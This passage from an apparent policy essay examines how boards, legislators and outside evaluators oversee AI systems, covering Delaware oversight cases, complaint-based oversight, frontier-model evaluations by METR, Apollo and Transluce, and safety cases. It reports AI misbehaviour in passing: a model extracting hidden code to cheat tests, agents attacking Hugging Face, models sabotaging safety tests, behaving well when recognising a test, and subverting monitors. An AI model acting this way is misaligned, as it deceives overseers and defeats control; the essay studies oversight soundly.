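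In 2021, a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that management reported on safety only when it chose to. They also alleged that the board had treated the first crash as a public-relations problem instead of a warning. The case settled for $237.5 million. Both rulings came before trial, when a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so neither established what the directors had done.

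The table applies the gaps alleged in these cases to the insurer, as if it were a Delaware company. The right-hand column is an inference, since neither case involved AI.

| Missing at Blue Bell or Boeing, as alleged | Possible equivalent for the claims agents |
|---|---|
| A board committee responsible for safety | A named committee responsible for the agents |
| Regular time to discuss safety | A quarterly report on errors found in random checks |
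| A rule requiring managers to report safety problems | Written triggers, such as any wrong payment above €100,000 |
| Minutes showing that directors discussed safety | Minutes recording the figures, the questions and what management did next |

A reporting system mainly improves the first link, by making it harder for managers to keep errors to themselves. The duty not to ignore warnings affects the last link. Neither helps directors understand the reports they receive. The law also requires a good-faith effort, but this standard is low enough that a board could meet it with a quarterly report that missed most of the agents' errors.

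The duty also may not cover every AI failure. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith, and the judge doubted that the duty covers business risks when the company has broken no law. An insurer that wrongly refuses claims may break insurance law, which would make it easier for shareholders to sue, but they might have no case if AI agents merely waste money.

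Shapira and colleagues worry about extending such duties. Each one may be reasonable alone, but together they fill the agenda, and directors hesitate to drop anything the law requires. They would have courts apply the oversight duty only to very important risks, and have regulators tell companies how to behave without specifying what the board must do. On that view, a quarterly AI report should replace an existing agenda item. The objection is strongest for minor uses of AI and weakest where AI runs the company's main business, as it would at an insurer whose AI agents decide claims.

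### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators oversee far more than any company board does, and they can't require every agency or AI developer to report to them each quarter. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz described two ways to oversee agencies. In a *police patrol*, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, through hearings, studies or inspections. In a *fire alarm* system, they set rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Legislators then deal with the problems people raise.

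McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms. Patrols spend time on harmless decisions and can still miss harmful ones. With alarms, the people harmed do the searching, and they have a strong motive and know their own case. This suits an overseer with little time and no expertise, but only if somebody notices the error and has a reason to complain, which isn't true of many AI errors.

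| AI error | Why nobody may complain |
|---|---|
| It pays a claim that the policy excludes | The customer gains from the mistake |
| It refuses a valid claim for €200 | The customer believes the explanation, or an appeal isn't worth the trouble |
| It ranks a good job applicant too low | The applicant never learns how the software ranked the others |
| It passes a model that can sabotage its own safety tests | The harm has not happened yet |

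If the insurer's agents misread one clause and wrongly refuse 2,000 small claims, and 2% of the customers complain, the company receives 40 letters. Each may look like an isolated complaint until somebody compares them and sees that they concern the same clause. An alarm system for AI would therefore need a place to collect and compare complaints from different people, and a rule that companies tell people when an AI made the decision and on what grounds.

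Alarms can also ring for years without effect. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically demanded money from welfare recipients, based on a crude averaging of their annual income. Many recipients complained within months, and a parliamentary committee investigated in 2017. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until late 2019. The error reached the overseers and some noticed it, but the third link failed.

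Complaints also can't measure an error rate, because the people who complain are not a random sample. Organised and well-educated people tend to complain more, so a legislature that relies on alarms may hear least about the people least able to object. Finding errors that no one complains about requires patrols, such as random audits of decisions or evaluators stationed inside AI companies.

### How politicians respond to evidence

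An alarm or an audit helps only if legislators are willing to change their minds. The largest experiments on this involved Brazilian mayors, who can adopt many policies on their own authority. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two of them, run with a national association of municipalities.

The first involved 764 officials, most of them mayors. They estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. They could then bid for the results of a real study, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they offered tickets worth about $36. Officials generally moved their estimates towards the results they were shown, and moved them further when the study was larger. They gave studies from developing countries no more weight than US ones. About a quarter did not change their estimates,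 but there was little sign that officials resisted results that contradicted their views.

Hjort and colleagues' second experiment covered 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were attending a convention. They invited a random half of the mayors to a 45-minute session, where a presenter described studies in which reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the control group were sending such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, the effect was therefore about four points.

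This result is encouraging for anyone briefing a busy politician, since a 45-minute session changed what some governments did more than a year later. However, reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a trusted organisation had arranged the session. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that the session may have worked partly by drawing attention to unpaid taxes, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

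More importantly for AI oversight, the experiment included no flawed study, so it can't show whether the mayors could have told good evidence from bad. An equally polished session about a useless AI system might have persuaded just as many of them.

Politicians can be less open to evidence when it touches on their political loyalties. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish local politicians to read simple figures comparing two service providers. When the figures favoured private provision, politicians who preferred public provision were more likely to misread them, and vice versa. Giving them more evidence made this worse. Christensen and Moynihan found in *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information* that asking politicians to justify their answers made them rely more on their prior attitudes. Politicians defend positions for a living, so having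 to give reasons may lead them to argue for their existing view instead of checking the evidence.

Both studies measured attitudes towards public and private services, which divide Danish parties, rather than party loyalty itself. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), Lee gave US state and local policymakers findings that were awkward for one party or the other, and they moved towards the evidence whichever party it suited. A plausible reason for the difference is that Lee told them what experts had concluded, whereas the Danish politicians had to interpret the figures themselves. A clear conclusion leaves legislators less room to interpret the evidence as they would like, but it also makes them more dependent on whoever wrote it.

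Legislators would probably read evidence with a more open mind before their party group has taken a position, for example on whether to delay Europe's AI rules. A committee could also show its members a system's error rates before telling them whether a public agency or a private company runs it. This would remove the labels that misled the Danish politicians, though no experiment seems to have tested it on legislators.

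### Advisers inside the legislature

A legislator who must choose between opposing experts faces the novice's problem again, and one solution is for the legislature to employ its own experts. The US Congress did this in 1972 when it set up the Office of Technology Assessment. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. Its staff wrote about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing, working with outside panels that included people on different sides of each issue. The reports usually set out options and their likely consequences without recommending one, which helped both parties use them.

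The office closed in 1995, after a new Republican majority withdrew its funding. It had cost roughly $20 million a year. Critics complained that its reports took too long, often more than a year, and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some also thought it leaned left, partly because of its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plans. Supporters answered that Congress had saved very little and lost advisers who worked only for it. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it again.

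Two older bodies took over parts of its work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and summarises what others have found, often quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, began doing technology assessments in 2002 and created a science and technology team in 2019. The team also publishes two-page introductions to new technologies, which suit legislators who have only a few minutes. The European Parliament, Britain and Germany set up technology advisers in the 1980s and early 1990s and still have them.

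An in-house adviser can improve the first two links. It can look for problems that a developer has left out of its submission and explain to members why they matter. Because the same staff serve members of both parties for many years, members can also track how reliable the staff's advice has been. But the adviser's access to information is limited. The Government Accountability Office can demand records from federal agencies, but it has no general right to inspect a private company's AI models, so on many questions about advanced AI it has to start from the developer's documents, as legislators do.

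I don't-know answers are also valuable from such an adviser.

### AI summaries of the papers

Directors are already using AI to cope with their reading. In *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* (Kragh, 2026), three-quarters of 777 board members reported using it in their board work.

In the survey the researchers ran with Orgbrain and the consultancy KPMG, summaries and drafting were among the most common uses. Board members mostly chose the tools themselves, often without any security check. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a smaller survey of 104 directors of US public companies. Of these, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, and about 30% had used it to summarise board papers. More than half said their company gave directors no guidance on using it.

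Companies often don't know this is happening. In *How boards are using AI today*, Cooper and Morrison (2026) found that most respondents to a survey of corporate governance staff were unsure whether their directors used such tools.

There is less evidence about legislators. The US House of Representatives announced in 2025 that it would give thousands of its staff access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that can summarise documents. No one has tested whether such tools make legislators or their staff better at spotting errors.

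In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) argues that AI could make boards less dependent on management, because directors can now do analysis that once required a staff. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI tools to boards. The argument holds if the tool can search customer complaints, court records or the agents' own logs. A tool that searches only the board papers can find a warning in an appendix, but not one that management left out.

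In *When risk gets lost in the noise*, Shackell and Williams (2026) describe management teams using AI to draft summaries and pick out key risks, and directors using AI to digest the result. A warning can then be lost in either round of summarising before a director reads it. According to Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*, the judge in the Star case saw considerable potential in these tools but cautioned directors against letting summaries replace careful reading.

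An AI summary can make each director more likely to spot a problem but the board as a whole less likely to. Suppose an appendix mentions that the agents refused a group of valid claims. If ten directors skim the papers separately and each has a 20% chance of spotting this, the chance that at least one does is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Suppose instead that all ten read the same AI summary, which includes the problem 70% of the time, and each has a 50% chance of noticing it there. Each director's chance rises to 35%, but the board's falls to 70%, because nobody sees the problem when the summary omits it. Real directors probably skip many of the same appendices, so the summary would lower the board's chance by less, and might even raise it.

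Ten directors could also divide the appendices among themselves. At 30 pages an hour, each could closely read a tenth of a 294-page set of papers in about an hour. They would all still have to read the main papers, because courts expect directors to engage with what they receive, however long it is, as Shackell and Williams note.

The danger is greater when the papers are about AI, because the tool may share the faults of the system it describes. If the claims agents misread an exclusion clause, a director's assistant built on the same model may misread it the same way and confirm that the refusals were correct. Using another company's model reduces this risk but does not remove it, because Hossain and colleagues found that leading models often make the same mistakes.

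A board may not know whether the two systems are related. APRA found some companies relying heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and software whose use of other companies' models was not clear. The insurer's directors could ask which model runs the claims agents and which one summarises their papers. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes a recruiter of directors who fears groupthink if boards rely on a tool that few of them can test.

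Some boards use AI to create disagreement instead. Birchall describes a director who asks it to argue against every proposed acquisition, which spares colleagues the awkwardness of playing devil's advocate. This could reduce the personal conflict that Waddell found when people took that role, but an AI that shares the agents' blind spots would still miss the most important objection.

Directors can test a summarising tool without understanding how it works. A company secretary could take an old set of board papers, add a serious problem to an appendix and check whether the summary mentions it. Repeating this with 20 different problems would give a rough hit rate. Some of the problems should be mistakes the claims agents have made, since a related model is most likely to miss those.

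## AI safety reviewers: documents, access and deadlines

People who review an AI model from outside depend on what its developer lets them see, and they often have only days to look at it. A company secretary, by contrast, can test a summarising tool on old board papers because the company holds all of them.

Several kinds of people review the most capable, or *frontier*, models, but few of them can stop a release. The developer's own staff test the model and report to executives or a safety committee. Outside evaluators run further tests or check the developer's reasoning. Public officials can ask for access, and in the EU they can now demand it.

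### Ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The main safety document was a *system card*, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) alone covers weapons, automated AI research, misalignment, hacking, harmful requests and the model's behaviour as an agent. Anthropic judged that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It referred readers to a separate risk report from August for the second judgment.

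Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as outside testers. According to METR (2026), its staff could send tasks to the model for 10 business days. They used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They wanted to know whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, or would do so once Anthropic's staff had Opus 5.5. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

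Anthropic wrote in the system card that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", referring to its conclusion about AI research. This is not an endorsement, though a hurried reader could take it as one. METR stated that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold and had not assessed the model's alignment. METR's summary therefore does not support the claim that the risk from misalignment was low.

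Outside evaluators may get much of their evidence from the developer. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and what METR already knew about earlier models. METR also ran its own tests, but only as a supplement.

METR's summary of Opus 5.5 came out the day the model was released. Anyone who relied on published documents, such as a legislator's adviser, could not start reading until customers already had access to the model.

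### Documents that change

Even published documents may change soon after release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first listed the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies and found that the figure was 2% two hours later. The rate listed for the previous model had also dropped, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI replied that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance.

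OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, according to the card's change log. The revision clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training and added that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone who finished reading before the revision missed this caveat, which would matter a great deal to a non-specialist.

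Outside reviews can be out of date by the time they are published. METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 47 days after making them, and directed readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. A reviewer should at least record the date and version of every document used to reach a judgment.

### What closer access revealed

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a reviewer's conclusion can depend on access. METR read a private version, along with other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

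The public report gave less reason than the private version to suspect that AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the best estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

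So readers of the public report saw a fairly clear "no", while METR saw something close to a tie. Even careful readers could not have noticed the difference, because the uncertainty was not in the public text. This is a failure at the first link in the chain from error to correction.

### Expert in one risk, lay in the others

METR reviewed only one section of the risk report, as it had with the previous report in February. For that section, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Few reviewers could examine every risk this closely.

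Few reviewers would know enough to assess every kind of risk. An expert on automated AI research may know little more about making pathogens than a company director. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Dividing the work this way makes sense, but whoever combines the reviews into one judgment about a release is a layperson in most of the subjects reviewed.

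A reviewer from another field can easily misread a specialist's number. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model had, for example, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's staff knew about this dependence, but a biologist who received only the score would have had no reason to ask how METR had handled cheating.

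### Asking an AI for a second opinion

A reviewer might ask an AI model for its view of an unfamiliar section. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on a similar task, judging proposals for AI safety research.

Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. They had about six minutes alone with each proposal and about four more to discuss it with a colleague, after which they could change their scores.

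These researchers had relevant expertise but little time, and they agreed surprisingly rarely. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers who weren't in the same discussion agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement reached 68% only when the first researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons. Baig and colleagues attribute this improvement to the combination of discussion and confidence. Their figures suggest that discussion did not improve agreement on less confident judgments.

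The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of these choices. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the worst with about 41%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so even the best score is hard to distinguish from guessing.

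Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same research question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. On those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Reversing the order of two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so a reviewer who asks for such a comparison should ask twice, with the order reversed the second time.

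Newer models did no better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that they are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. General ability is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can give this kind of advice.

Suppose a researcher who is right 77% of the time consults a model that is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the researcher is right is:

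$$\frac{0.77 \times 0.40}{0.77 \times 0.40 + 0.23 \times 0.60} \approx 0.69$$

The researcher should therefore never switch to the model's answer. If the model agreed with the researcher, the researcher's chance of being right would rise from 77% to 83%, but agreement from a model at chance level would add nothing. A layperson who could only guess would gain more from the model, improving from 50% to 60%, but would still be wrong 40% of the time and might feel much more confident than 60% accuracy justifies.

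The labels in TASTE are researchers' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, so a model that disagrees with the researchers might sometimes be right. Judging a proposal also differs from checking a safety report. An adviser may be more useful for questions whose answers the reviewer can look up. For example, it could list the tests the developer built after training, with a quotation for each. TASTE did not measure this.

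### Evaluators inside the company

Testing the finished model for two weeks misses problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's AI agents attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a problem that arose long before there was a final model to test. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use.

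In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower and differ between agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of two of these agreements.

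| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the developer may redact | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
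| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR's work at OpenAI will focus on misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment.

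OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx says employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

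Even generous access does not ensure that the public sees the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors build AI faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader right than those in the table.

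That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But the director or legislator then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, so Goldman's question of how a novice should choose an expert comes up again. METR does well on conflicts of interest because it takes no payment for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it still depends on companies for access and computing, so a company that disliked a review could offer less the next time.

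The right to describe redactions gives readers some protection. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all disclose that a developer's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A reader with ten minutes could start with these lists, because they take no technical knowledge to read and show where the evaluator has the least support for its confidence.

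### Who can delay a release

Most outside evaluators can only publish or privately warn the company. At OpenAI, Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its members may therefore be better placed than anyone else outside management to act on a bad result. However, any member without a technical background will face the same difficulty as the insurer's director.

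Governments can also slow a release informally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed US officials its plans before the June launch. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the models only to a small group of trusted partners.

The European Commission has had formal powers over developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. Developers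 that break the rules or refuse access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are much stronger than METR's, but a developer can still release a model in the EU without waiting for the Commission to evaluate it. Officials also face the same shortage of expertise as everybody else, and the independent experts they appoint may well come from the same few organisations that already work with the developers.

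### Arguments a reviewer can sample

In a *safety case*, the developer states that a system is safe enough for a particular use, breaks this claim into smaller ones and ties each to evidence. A reviewer with two hours can then choose one claim and look at the evidence for it. With a system card, the reviewer first has to work out which of the many test results support the conclusion.

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI has roughly this form and will examine four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' control. The second and third columns below are suggestions that nobody has tested with real reviewers.

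| Claim | What a non-specialist could sample | What the sample could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks, with the behaviour that earned a reward | Rewards for subversion that nobody recognised |
| Demanding tests do not provoke subversion | The failures, and which tests the developer wrote after training | A model that behaves well because it recognises a test |
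| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Random transcripts, including some that no monitor flagged | Rare attempts |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Planted examples and the share that monitors caught | Attempts unlike the planted ones |

Setting out the claims also shows how they depend on one another. If OpenAI's monitors detect no attempts at subversion during internal use, this is reassuring only if they would have detected one. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the claim about detection, and should also pick the samples at random instead of accepting the developer's selection.

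Current evidence may be too weak to support a safety case. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that the model learned to pass them in training. A safety case could link every claim to a document and still leave a layperson, or even an expert, unable to judge whether the documents support the claims.

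A polished argument can also lead reviewers to look for support instead of faults, much as Recchia's freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers after researching them. Other industries have had this problem. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the dangers they were supposed to find.

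This objection applies to system cards too, since developers write them to show that a model is safe. A safety case at least makes it easier to assign someone to attack each claim. The developer could also be required to state, beside each claim, what result would have refuted it and who looked for that result. In its reports on OpenAI, Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess. A reviewer could ask a developer for a similar list before reading its argument.
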